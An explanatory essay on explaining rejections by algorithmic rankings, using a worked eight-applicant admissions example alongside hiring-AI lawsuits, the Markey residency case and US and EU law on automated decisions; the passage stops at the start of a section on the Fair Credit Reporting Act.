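# Explaining Algorithmic Rankings: What People Need to Know About a Rejection and How Far After-the-Fact Explanations Can Be Trusted

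## Why is a rejection by a ranking harder to explain than a low score?

Algorithmic ranking uses a formula or a statistical model to put people in order. Employers rank job applicants this way, universities rank prospective students, lenders rank borrowers and transplant services rank patients. Most of these organisations can take only some of the people on the list, so they work down from the top until the places run out, and everyone further down is turned away or has to wait.

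A rejection by a ranking is harder to explain than a low score mostly because a person's place in a ranking also depends on who else applied. A prediction about one person, such as the chance that a borrower will default, can be explained using only that person's information. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to give reasons for what models produce, built many of its methods for predictions of this kind.

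### How a ranking turns people away

In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) use "ranker" for the formula or model that puts a set of candidates in order. Its features are the pieces of information it uses about each candidate, such as a grade or a test result. The top-k are the k best-placed candidates, and the cut-off is the rank or score below which candidates miss out.

Some rankers are written by hand. A committee picks the features, weights each by how much it thinks that feature should count towards merit, and sorts people by the weighted total. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) points out that university league tables commonly work this way. A hiring committee might do the same with scores for aptitude and experience.

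In a learned ranker, developers give a model many past examples, and the training procedure works out how to weigh the features. The UK's system for donated livers works this way, so no committee decided how much a given blood result should count. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues used national registry data to build one model of how long patients survive on the waiting list and another of how long they survive after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score combines the two. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service has used this score since 2018 to match livers to adult patients nationally instead of by region.

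Both kinds of ranker only put people in order, and some people are rejected because capacity is limited. In the 2022 model of admissions in *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions*, a college turns away a student who fails its eligibility rules, however many places it has left. The student's own file fully explains that rejection. By contrast, a student who falls below a capacity cut-off would have got in with a few more places or a few fewer rivals. Patients waiting for a liver are like this second student. The British Liver Trust explains that there are too few donor livers, and that each one goes first to the person on the UK list with the highest score for that particular liver. The others keep waiting, though they have done nothing wrong and no doctor has refused them.

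In hiring, this arrangement has led to a dispute over whether anyone made a decision. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* say that screening software from the company Workday discriminated against applicants over forty. One Workday tool compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it neither recommends people nor screens them out. The judge disagreed, based on the allegations as they stood, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She held that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, and that a "low" match could count as a denied recommendation. She left open whether anything else short of "strong" would count too. She also distinguished the case from one where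 software only applies criteria that the employer chose, which she compared to an employer sorting its own spreadsheet.

Workday maintains that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control, according to the Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In November 2026 the company was still asking the court not to let the applicants sue as a group, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

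Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that another vendor, Eightfold, scores applicants from 0 to 5 and ranks them against one another, and that employers typically look only at the people near the top and often discard the rest unread. Eightfold disputes the claims, according to Kulp's *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026). If the allegations are right, the vendor can truthfully say that it only supplied scores, and the employer can truthfully say that it only started from the top. An applicant whose application went unread would then have nobody to ask for a reason.

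### Eight applicants and four interviews

Pliatsika and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Eight people apply to a college that can interview four. For each of them the college has a GPA (the average of their school grades), a result in the SAT (a standard US admissions test) and an essay mark, all on the same small scale. It computes

score = 0.4 × GPA + 0.4 × SAT + 0.2 × essay

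and interviews the top four.

| Rank | Applicant | GPA | SAT | Essay | Score | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | yes |
| 2 | Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | yes |
| 3 | Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | yes |
| 4 | Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | yes |
| 5 | Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | no |
| 6 | Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | no |
| 7 | Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | no |
| 8 | Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | no |

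Nothing here is secret or complicated, but Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) warn in an earlier version of the paper that even a formula anyone can read may give results its own designer cannot predict or explain.

The essay has the smallest weight, half that of the GPA or the SAT. Yet if the college ranked applicants by essay mark alone, the printed top four would be the same, in the same order. Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that the essay matters most to the outcome. This can happen because GPA and SAT add up to nine for each of the first six applicants. Those two features therefore give all six 3.6 points, and only the essay separates them. GPA and SAT make a difference further down, where Leo and Osi have lower totals. A weight shows what one extra point is worth, but how much a feature shapes the order also depends on how far the candidates differ on it and on whether their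 differences on other features cancel out.

The example is a little weaker than it looks, though. Eli, Fay, Leo and Osi all have an essay mark of 3, and Eli is fourth only because the printed ranking lists ties alphabetically. With ties treated the same way, ranking by SAT alone also picks the college's four, Bob, Cal, Dia and Eli, but with Eli ahead of Dia. GPA has the same weight as SAT, yet ranking by GPA alone replaces two of the four with Fay and Kat. This comparison supports the general point about weights better than it supports the claim that the essay is the most important feature.

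An applicant's score can also change while their rank stays the same, or the reverse. If Dia's essay mark rose from 4 to 5, her score would go up from 4.4 to 4.6, but she would still be third. This case also involves a tie, since she would now be level with Bob and Cal, but the same thing can happen without one. If Osi got full marks for the essay, the score would rise from 3.0 to 3.4, which is still last by a clear margin. Ranks can also change when scores don't. If Cal withdrew, Fay would move into the top four with the same score of 4.2. If a ninth applicant scored 4.3, Eli would lose his interview even though his marks had not changed.

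A person's score depends only on their own features and the formula, but their rank also depends on everyone else in the pool. A method that explains a decision by measuring what moves the score can therefore single out a feature whose improvement would not have changed the person's rank. For this reason, Pliatsika and colleagues built a method that divides responsibility for a person's rank, or for their presence in the top-k, among the features.

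Fay's rejection is the hardest to explain. She and Eli both score 4.2, which is not a low score, but he gets an interview and she does not. Since their scores are the same, her score cannot explain why she is out. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) suggests asking, in such cases, what drove the margin between two particular people. Fay gains 0.4 points over Eli from her better GPA, he gains 0.4 points over her from his better SAT, and the essay gives neither an advantage. The margin is therefore zero, and the tie was broken by alphabetical order.

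The tie depends on the weights. *The General Stability of Ranking* is about this kind of fragility, where different but equally reasonable weights give different orders. If 0.01 of the weight moves from SAT to GPA, making them 0.39 and 0.41, Fay scores 4.21 and Eli 4.19. If it moves the other way, Eli scores higher. Presumably nobody at the college would argue that 0.40 is a better weight than 0.39 or 0.41.

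An essay mark of 4 would have got Fay in. Knowing this might help her next year, but it does not explain why she lost to Eli, who did not have a 4 either.

Real admissions systems have the same problem. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* describes the French university platform in 2017. Some courses could not legally select on grades or motivation letters, but they still had to rank applicants because places were limited. The platform gave priority to local applicants, then used the applicants' own lists of preferences. If there were still too many people, it chose at random between equivalent candidates. Applicants found this hard to accept, and one wrote online of their surprise at hearing that "my future is based on chance". The reason was accurate and complete, but it had nothing to do with the applicant.

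### What counts as an explanation

Anyone can work out such reasons on paper for three features and eight people, but with a learned ranker and thousands of applicants, they usually have to come from a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces afterward. For example, a program might run the ranker repeatedly with Fay's marks altered and report which mark affected her rank most.

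An explanation can cover one case or the whole model. Researchers call the first kind local and the second global. "Fay tied with Eli and lost the tie" is a local explanation. "GPA and SAT count for 40% each and the essay for 20%" is a global one, which a college might print in its prospectus. It is correct, but it doesn't help Fay understand the rejection.

An explanation also has to be true of the model, and people are poor judges of that from the wording alone. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg drew the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Suppose the college tells Fay that it was looking for more leadership experience. She may well believe it, but the formula contains no such feature. Jacovi and Goldberg's own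 example is a text generator trained on explanations written by humans. It learns to sound like a human explaining a decision, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to the model's actual reasons. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst outcome when it has legal consequences. The concern remains even as language models improve. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that fluent, persuasive explanations can hide a model's failures.

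Faithfulness is also harder to define for a ranking than it sounds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so one can assess it only for a definite claim, and that researchers test the claim against comparison points. The college's explanation to Fay, "Your essay kept you out," is accurate if she is compared with Dia, who has the same GPA and SAT result and one more point for the essay, but wrong if she is compared with Eli, whose essay mark is the same as hers. Until someone specifies the comparison, the explanation is neither true nor false.

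The remaining terms, trust and reliance, concern the people who use a ranking. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. An admissions officer shows trust when she ticks "I have confidence in this system", and she shows reliance when she invites the top four applicants without opening any other file, whatever she ticked. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warned that studies of explanations risked measuring one and reporting the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

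Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is typically unintentional. Suppose a clerk typed Kat's essay mark as 2 when the reader had given it a 5. Her true score is 4.6, level with Bob's. An officer who has the marked essay on her desk and still leaves Kat off the list is overrelying on the ranker. The definition works here because there is a right answer to compare with. There is no right answer between Eli and Fay, so nobody can say whether an officer who takes the fourth name on the list has relied on the ranker too much.

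## What do rejected people and decision-makers each need to know?

Suppose the college writes to Fay and Kat with reasons for turning them down. Each might use the letter to check that the college had the right marks, to contest the decision, or to do better next year. The admissions officer also needs reasons, mostly to know when to override the list, and whoever runs the system may have to justify it to an auditor. These purposes require different information. Pliatsika and colleagues similarly sort the uses of ranking explanations into auditing, recourse (helping people improve their result) and designing a better ranking procedure.

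### What each purpose requires

**Checking facts.** Suppose the clerk did mistype Kat's essay mark. To find the mistake, Kat needs to see the marks that went into the formula and the mark on the essay itself. Neither the weights nor a list of the features that pulled her down would help. If the college told her, accurately, that the essay mark in its records kept her out, she would probably conclude that she had written a bad essay.

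**Contesting the decision.** Fay's marks are correct, so checking them won't help her. Her best objection is to the tie-break, but she can only raise it if she knows she tied with Eli and that the college settled the tie alphabetically. Neither the weights in the prospectus nor advice about her essay would tell her this, and the advice might distract her from a rule she could reasonably challenge. She also needs someone who can change the result. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, distinguish influence over the data a decision-maker considers from the ability to appeal or change the outcome. They did not expect the explanations in their experiment to increase people's sense of that ability much.

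To improve for next time, Fay needs to know that one more essay point would have been enough. Kat, if her 2 is correct, needs two more, because one would only bring her level with Eli and Fay, and she would lose the tie to both. They can't work this out from being told that they came fifth and sixth. Whether the advice works also depends on how the other applicants do. If Fay and Kat both raised their essay marks to 4 and nobody else changed, they would tie with Dia at 4.4, with two places left after Bob and Cal. Dia and Fay would get those places, and Kat would miss out again despite doing what the college suggested.

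**Overriding the list.** The officer has to decide whether to follow the ranking for a particular applicant. In Kat's case, the officer needs to see the marked essay next to the typed mark. In Fay's, she needs to see that fourth and fifth place have the same score, which a plain list of names hides. She could then read both files closely or try to find a fifth interview slot. She also needs to know what the formula leaves out, because her own knowledge of an applicant could add something there. Advice on how Fay could improve her essay doesn't help the officer decide.

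An auditor looks for patterns that nobody could see in one letter. If the college breaks every tie the way it broke Fay's, applicants with names late in the alphabet will lose places year after year, even though Fay's case looks like bad luck on its own. To find this out, the auditor needs the marks, ranks and tie-breaks for everyone, including the people who got in, and even perfectly accurate letters to all the rejected applicants would not supply them.

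The college may also want people to accept its decision. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2017) warns that the person explaining may want to create trust while the person asking wants to understand. He also distinguishes explanations from justifications, which argue that a decision was good but don't necessarily describe how anyone reached it. "We chose the applicants best suited to the course" is a justification, and Fay and Kat could not use it for any of their purposes.

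### Why her and not me?

The finding Miller stresses most is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another they expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil".

The same question can have different foils, and an answer that works for one may fail for another. In Miller's example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well.

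Miller's review includes three kinds of contrast from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, and all three apply to admissions. Fay could ask why the college rejected her instead of interviewing her, which compares two outcomes for one person. She could ask why Eli got an interview when she didn't, which compares two people. If she had applied before, she could ask why marks that were good enough last year were too low this year.

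A borrower who is refused a loan will mostly ask why it was refused rather than approved. People rejected in a ranking are more likely to compare themselves with others, because someone else got what they wanted. Fay can compare herself with a real applicant who has real marks and got the interview. Miller also reports that people tend to ask about events they find unexpected, and Fay has reason to be surprised because her GPA is as high as anyone's in the pool. If she asks why this year's result differs from last year's, the reason may have nothing to do with her, such as stronger rivals.

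Contrastive answers are often easier to give than complete ones. Pointing out that the animal has six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider". A full account would need to cover everything that makes something a beetle. Similarly, "Dia had one more point for her essay" completely explains why Dia placed above Fay, because their other marks are identical. Fay can understand it without knowing the weights or anything about the other six applicants.

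For Lipton, a sensible contrast requires two cases that are mostly alike, so that their differences stand out. Fay's comparison with Dia meets this condition, but the one with Bob doesn't, because he and Fay differ on all three marks. Fay probably cares most about the comparison with Eli, who got the last interview because Eli comes before Fay in the alphabet.

In practice, people often leave the foil unstated. Fay will probably just write, "Could you tell me why I wasn't selected?" Miller suggests asking people which foil they have in mind or inferring it from what they would find abnormal. The college could ask Fay, though she may not know who got in. Miller also warns against answering a contrastive question with a complete explanation of each case. If the college sent Fay a full breakdown of her score and another of Eli's, she would still have to find the difference herself.

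Not every request for a reason may work this way. Van Bouwel and Weber think that some questions have no hidden foil, and that people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole chain of causes. Auditors often ask questions like this. Also, much of the research in Miller's review is about how people explain everyday events to one another, and he infers from it what they will want from AI. Studies that show people automated decisions test this more directly.

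### How people respond to the reasons they get

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, wrote short fictional cases in which a computer decided against someone. The person might fail to get a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, lose a seat on an overbooked flight, or find their bank account frozen. The researchers added one of four styles of explanation, or none:

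- input influence, which lists the features and gives a number for how much each counted for or against the person;
- sensitivity, which states how different a feature would have had to be to change the outcome;
- case-based, which describes the most similar person in the model's training data;
- demographic, which gives statistics for people of, say, the same age or gender.

In a laboratory study in a small UK city, nineteen people each talked through fifteen cases. Several judged a decision partly by whether the person affected could have done anything about it. One approved of refusing a loan when the lender also told the applicant what would have been enough to get it. Another said of a demographic explanation, "That gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with." Some objected to any judgement based on how similar people had behaved. This fits Miller's warning that statistics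 rarely satisfy people unless the explanation also gives a cause.

The team then ran two online studies. In the first, 325 people each judged twelve cases, seeing either the same style of explanation throughout or none. The style made little difference to how just they found the decisions, except when they judged whether the process was fair (in the loan cases only) and whether the computer had considered appropriate factors. In the second, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. Here the style did make a difference, and people judged case-based explanations worst, most consistently in comparison with sensitivity explanations.

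A rejected applicant usually gets one letter, so the larger study is closer to their position. It suggests that rewriting the letter in another style would make little difference to how fair the rejection seems. Participants' ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome were more weakly correlated with how well they understood the process (0.36) than with how fair they thought it was (0.69).

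However, participants judged invented people, and the explanations did not come from a real model. Binns and colleagues deliberately set faithfulness aside, so their results show how reasons come across to people, but not whether people notice a false one. They also left the overbooked flights out of the online studies because nearly all laboratory participants had found those cases very unfair. Unfortunately, those cases come closest to a ranking with a capacity cut-off, since someone has to lose a seat however good everyone's claim is.

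Schoeffer and colleagues varied the amount of information in explanations of an automated loan decision, rather than the style. They told people different combinations of the relevant factors, how important each factor was, and what would have changed the outcome. Some groups saw everything another group saw, plus more. Participants then rated the system's "informational fairness", meaning whether it gave them enough information to understand the process and judge if it was fair. The researchers predicted that more information would raise this rating and make the system seem more trustworthy. The amount of information significantly affected perceived informational fairness, as did how much people thought they knew about AI. People who rated informational fairness higher tended to see the system as more trustworthy.

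In open-ended answers, participants wanted advice they could act on. They also wanted to know how raising each factor would affect the result, for example whether more income always helps. The college can easily explain this, because a higher mark never lowers a score under its formula. Participants also wanted explanations to be consistent with their expectations and with one another. Consistency is harder to achieve in a ranking, because Fay's essay counts against her when she is compared with Dia but not when she is compared with Eli. She could easily think this is a contradiction unless the college makes clear that the comparison has changed.

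*AI in Hiring* (Egan, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy in which 246 working-age adults in the United States completed online job applications and were accepted or rejected. The researchers told them that the decision-maker was unbiased. Participants generally believed this about a hiring manager, with or without help from an algorithm, but doubted it about an algorithm working alone. In a separate survey, university students rated AI as fairer and more objective than the working adults did. Piercy guesses that this is because the students had not yet been through many job searches.

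A claim to be unbiased explains little, since an applicant cannot check it or act on it. The study therefore shows that employers should not expect much from reassurance, but it does not show how applicants would react to specific reasons. Many applicants start out sceptical. In a survey of 1,200 US job seekers by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, only 8% thought that AI screening makes hiring fairer (Fortune, 2025).

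Employers also lack information. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Fortune that employers get so many applications that they can't tell which ones deserve attention. Egan quotes Alan Price, head of talent acquisition at the HR company Deel, who says many companies' own teams are unclear about where or how they are using AI. These are remarks from people in the business, and systematic interviews with recruiters would be better evidence. But if Price is right, some recruiters don't even know whether software has removed applicants from a ranking before they see it, so they can't override those rejections.

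Egan also cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which 71% of business leaders said their organisation let AI reject candidates without human oversight. But Mike Bradshaw of Pinpoint, another HR software company, says that employers commonly automate rejections based on simple criteria such as location or experience, and that AI making subtle decisions by itself is still the exception. The difference matters because a rejection under a location rule is much easier to explain than a low place in a ranking.

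### Chad Markey's synthetic applicants

In 2026, news outlets covered a medical student's attempt to find out why hospitals had rejected him. According to Futurism, Chad Markey, 33, was about to graduate from an Ivy League medical school and had applied for residency, the hospital training that follows medical school in the United States. Similar classmates got interviews, but he got only rejections. Labor Days, an employment-law column, gives more detail. Both accounts draw on a WIRED report, so they do not independently confirm each other.

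Markey had taken leave from medical school for treatment of a life-threatening illness, but his application gave only "personal reasons" for it. He suspected that Cortex, software from the company Thalamus that residency programmes use in reviewing applications, might be penalising that phrase. He asked what had happened but, according to Labor Days, got no answers. He also requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law.

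He then tried to reconstruct the system by creating 6,000 synthetic applicants and using the AI coding tools Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to build a program based on the company's patents. The program's sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is, reportedly scored medically precise descriptions of leave far higher than "personal reasons".

Synthetic applicants are a sensible way to study a program because a researcher can change one phrase and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with real classmates. If the reports are right, Markey showed that his reconstruction treats the two descriptions very differently.

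The rest is inference. A patent describes an invention that a company may never use, so he would also need to know that the real Cortex contains something similar, that it ran on his application, that the programmes saw and used the result, and that other wording would have got him interviews. Labor Days skips these steps and presents the cause as established. It also asserts that no human would have reacted to the phrase in this way, which seems doubtful, because a busy doctor reading the file might also have hesitated over an unexplained absence.

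Thalamus denies that its AI scored or ranked applicants in Markey's cycle. It describes the AI as supporting human decisions, and the function it lists is grade normalisation, which makes grades from different medical schools comparable. Labor Days finds the denial unconvincing because the company does use AI to normalise grades. But adjusting grades is a different task from rating how someone describes an illness, so this use is weak evidence that the AI also rated those descriptions.

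Labor Days reports that doctors at a national meeting saw applicants' grades change on the Cortex screen. The company's chief executive called this a display problem that occurred when users clicked too quickly. If a programme had seen a wrong grade for Markey, he would have had a simple factual error to correct. Experiments with the wording of his leave could not have revealed that error.

Markey mainly needed a record of his own case: the grades each programme saw, any score or label the software attached to him, and whether anyone opened his file. With that, he could have ruled several theories in or out. The company also had an interest in such a record because, if its denial is true, the record would have supported that denial better than a general statement about what its AI does.

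### When more detail causes problems

Some rejected people have a legal right to certain information, but organisations shouldn't necessarily tell them everything. A full answer can harm other applicants, and some detail doesn't help the person who asked.

A complete contrastive explanation can reveal another applicant's private data. Suppose the college gives Fay a feature-by-feature breakdown of her tie with Eli. Fay knows her own marks and can read the weights in the prospectus, so she can work out everything in Eli's file: a GPA of 4, an SAT result of 5 and an essay mark of 3.

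The college could write instead, "You had the same score as the last person we interviewed, and we broke the tie alphabetically." This still gives Fay what she needs to object, but it reveals less. If marks are whole numbers from 1 to 5, six different sets of marks produce a score of 4.2. In a pool of eight, though, she might still guess who the person was.

An explanation can also pressure applicants to disclose private information. If Markey's theory were correct, the most useful advice for him would have been to name his illness. Other applicants would then learn that they lose interviews by keeping a diagnosis private. A residency programme ought to question its software before passing on such advice.

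**Trade secrecy.** A vendor may want to keep its formula from competitors, but people can work it out by comparing individual explanations. Suppose the college kept its weights secret and told each rejected applicant only their marks and score. Fay, Kat and Leo could still recover the complete formula by comparing letters. Fay and Kat differ by one essay point and 0.2 in score, so the essay has a weight of 0.2. Fay and Leo differ by one GPA point and 0.4 in score, so GPA has a weight of 0.4. They could then calculate the SAT weight from any one applicant's marks and score.

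A learned ranker with hundreds of features would be much harder to recover this way. The Markey case suggests that secrecy can also hurt the vendor. The patents were public, and without an explanation from the company, people discussed a reconstruction that may not resemble its product.

One participant in the laboratory study by Binns and colleagues worried that explanations would encourage people to "work out how to game the algorithm". A single remark isn't evidence that people do this, but the concern is reasonable where applicants can change a feature without changing the quality it is supposed to measure. Fay could raise her essay mark by practising, which would make her a better applicant, or by paying someone to write the essay, which would make the mark a less reliable measure of her ability. Telling her that she needs one more essay point encourages both. Showing her the marks on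 file mostly helps her find mistakes, so a worry about gaming is a poor reason to withhold the marks.

More detail can also make a decision seem less fair. One participant in the same study saw exact figures and decided that the computer must be using arbitrary thresholds. She may have been right, since somebody did choose the thresholds, and in Fay's case the exact figures would show how arbitrary the choice between her and Eli was. Schoeffer and colleagues review earlier research, including a finding that some people rate an algorithm as less fair once they understand it, if it conflicts with their own idea of fairness. They also cite work on automated job interviews suggesting that employers might withhold some information to avoid negative reactions. Withholding it would help the employer, but an applicant who reacts badly to an accurate reason may have found something worth contesting.

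Most of these conflicts are about what applicants are told. An auditor bound by confidentiality can see every mark, the full formula and all the tie-breaks without revealing Eli's marks to Fay or the vendor's formula to its competitors. Fay would still need the sentence about the tie, because an audit might improve the rule for later applicants without reopening her case.

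## What must a rejected person be told by law?

Whether Fay could demand that sentence depends on where she applied and what she applied for. Much of the law on explaining automated rejections comes from lending, where a bank can compare each borrower with a pass mark rather than with other applicants. Applying that law to rankings takes some interpretation. Job applicants in the United States are now trying to extend one of the credit laws to hiring.

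### Principal reasons in US lending

When a US lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle the applicant to specific reasons. Lenders give them in an adverse action notice. The compliance site BankersOnline quotes the regulation as requiring the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't meet this requirement by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. If the college were a lender, it could not lawfully answer Fay with "your score was too low".

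*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the principal reasons a lender gives to accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the Bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

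The comment allows several ways of choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to Fay and Kat and shows how many points of the final score each of them lost on SAT and essay. Neither lost any points on GPA.

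| | Compared with Eli, who only just got in | Compared with Eli and Dia | Compared with all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay, SAT | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fay, essay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kat, SAT | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Kat, essay | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The main reason for Kat's rejection is her SAT result if the college compares her with Eli alone, but her essay if it adds Dia or uses the whole pool. All of these comparisons seem to fit the comment, which refers to applicants "at or slightly above" the minimum passing score and doesn't define "slightly". Two lenders could therefore give the same person different principal reasons and both comply. The comment also doesn't require a lender to test its method, for instance by changing the factors given as reasons and rerunning the model.

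Fay would probably be told about her SAT result, and perhaps her essay, but not about the alphabetical tie-break. Under the comment, reasons from a scoring system must relate only to factors that the system scored, and the college did not score her name. The problem would rarely come up in lending, where everyone who reaches the pass mark passes. With a pass mark of 4.2, both Fay and Eli would have got in.

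The duty still applies when a person makes the final decision. If a lender rejects an application on its score alone, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Some lenders send applications with borderline scores to an officer, and if the officer refuses one, the reasons must come from both stages.

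If a lender used a credit score in refusing someone, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB warns that these factors do not replace the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender that refuses someone because of unpaid debts must say so, and cannot just report that it consulted a credit file.

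### Do the circulars on complex models still stand?

In May 2022, the CFPB published Circular 2022-03 on models that lenders themselves may not understand. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular required lenders to give precise reasons even when their models did not let them identify those reasons accurately. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) quotes the agency's argument that law-abiding companies had long used advanced methods and still explained their decisions. Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms that come with Regulation B.

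The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew dozens of other documents at the same time. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned in part that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn unless it was needed to reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal left Regulation B in place. A copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026 still includes the sample forms and the rule that lenders need not explain how a factor counted. The official comment also remains, and it makes no exception for complicated models. A lender that cannot tell which factors mattered would struggle to show that its reasons are accurate. A lender that picks the nearest item on a sample form when the real reason isn't listed would be leaving out a principal reason. Rejected applicants have lost an official statement that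 complexity is no excuse, but they can still make the same argument from the regulation.

### When does a score count as the decision in Europe?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies beyond credit, and its preamble mentions online recruitment as well as loans. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

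The word "solely" could make these rules easy to avoid when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw that she might not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender lacked the information.

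The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment by holding that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). The court did not hold that every score is a decision. It relied on the German court's description of bank practice, in which a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

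So it matters how people use a ranking. If an employer almost never looks below the top few names on a vendor's list, the vendor's ranking may well count as a decision. It probably doesn't if recruiters read every application and regularly choose people from further down. The applicant usually can't tell which happened. Fay's college does its own ranking, so no second company is involved, but an admissions officer who invites the top four without opening a file has arguably left the decision to the formula.

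Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems. The explanation covers the role the system played and the main elements of the decision, and the right applies even if the decision was not solely automated. The act takes effect in stages, so whether someone can use this right depends partly on the date of the decision.

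### What a useful explanation contains

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the information was untrue.

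An expert appointed by that court proposed that CK get the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate. In Fay's case, the equivalent would be a list of the other applicants' results.

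The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not use either. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and a company can't use the system's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

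The words "actually applied" mean that, at least formally, the law requires the explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result it used, including why this differed from the favourable one it had sent to CK. Another part of Article 15 gives people access to their own data so they can check it for errors. That would help Kat find out whether someone had mistyped her essay mark.

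The judgment would allow the college to tell Fay, "With one more point for your essay, you would have had an interview." This is true and easy to understand, but it leaves out the tie. Fay would have a good argument that the explanation is incomplete, because her name is personal data, the college used it to put her below Eli, and the court requires an explanation that lets her understand which of her data the college used. No court has to accept this argument, since the judgment concerned credit scores and not tie-breaks, but the argument follows the judgment's wording closely.

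The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade or business secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is similar to letting a confidential auditor look at Eli's marks, except that the authority or court can also pass some of the information on to Fay.

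### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected credit applicants the principal reasons for the decision, but US job applicants have no equivalent right. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 instead. They sued Eightfold on January 20, 2026, arguing that a "Match Score" used to rank candidates is a "consumer report" under the Act, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026).

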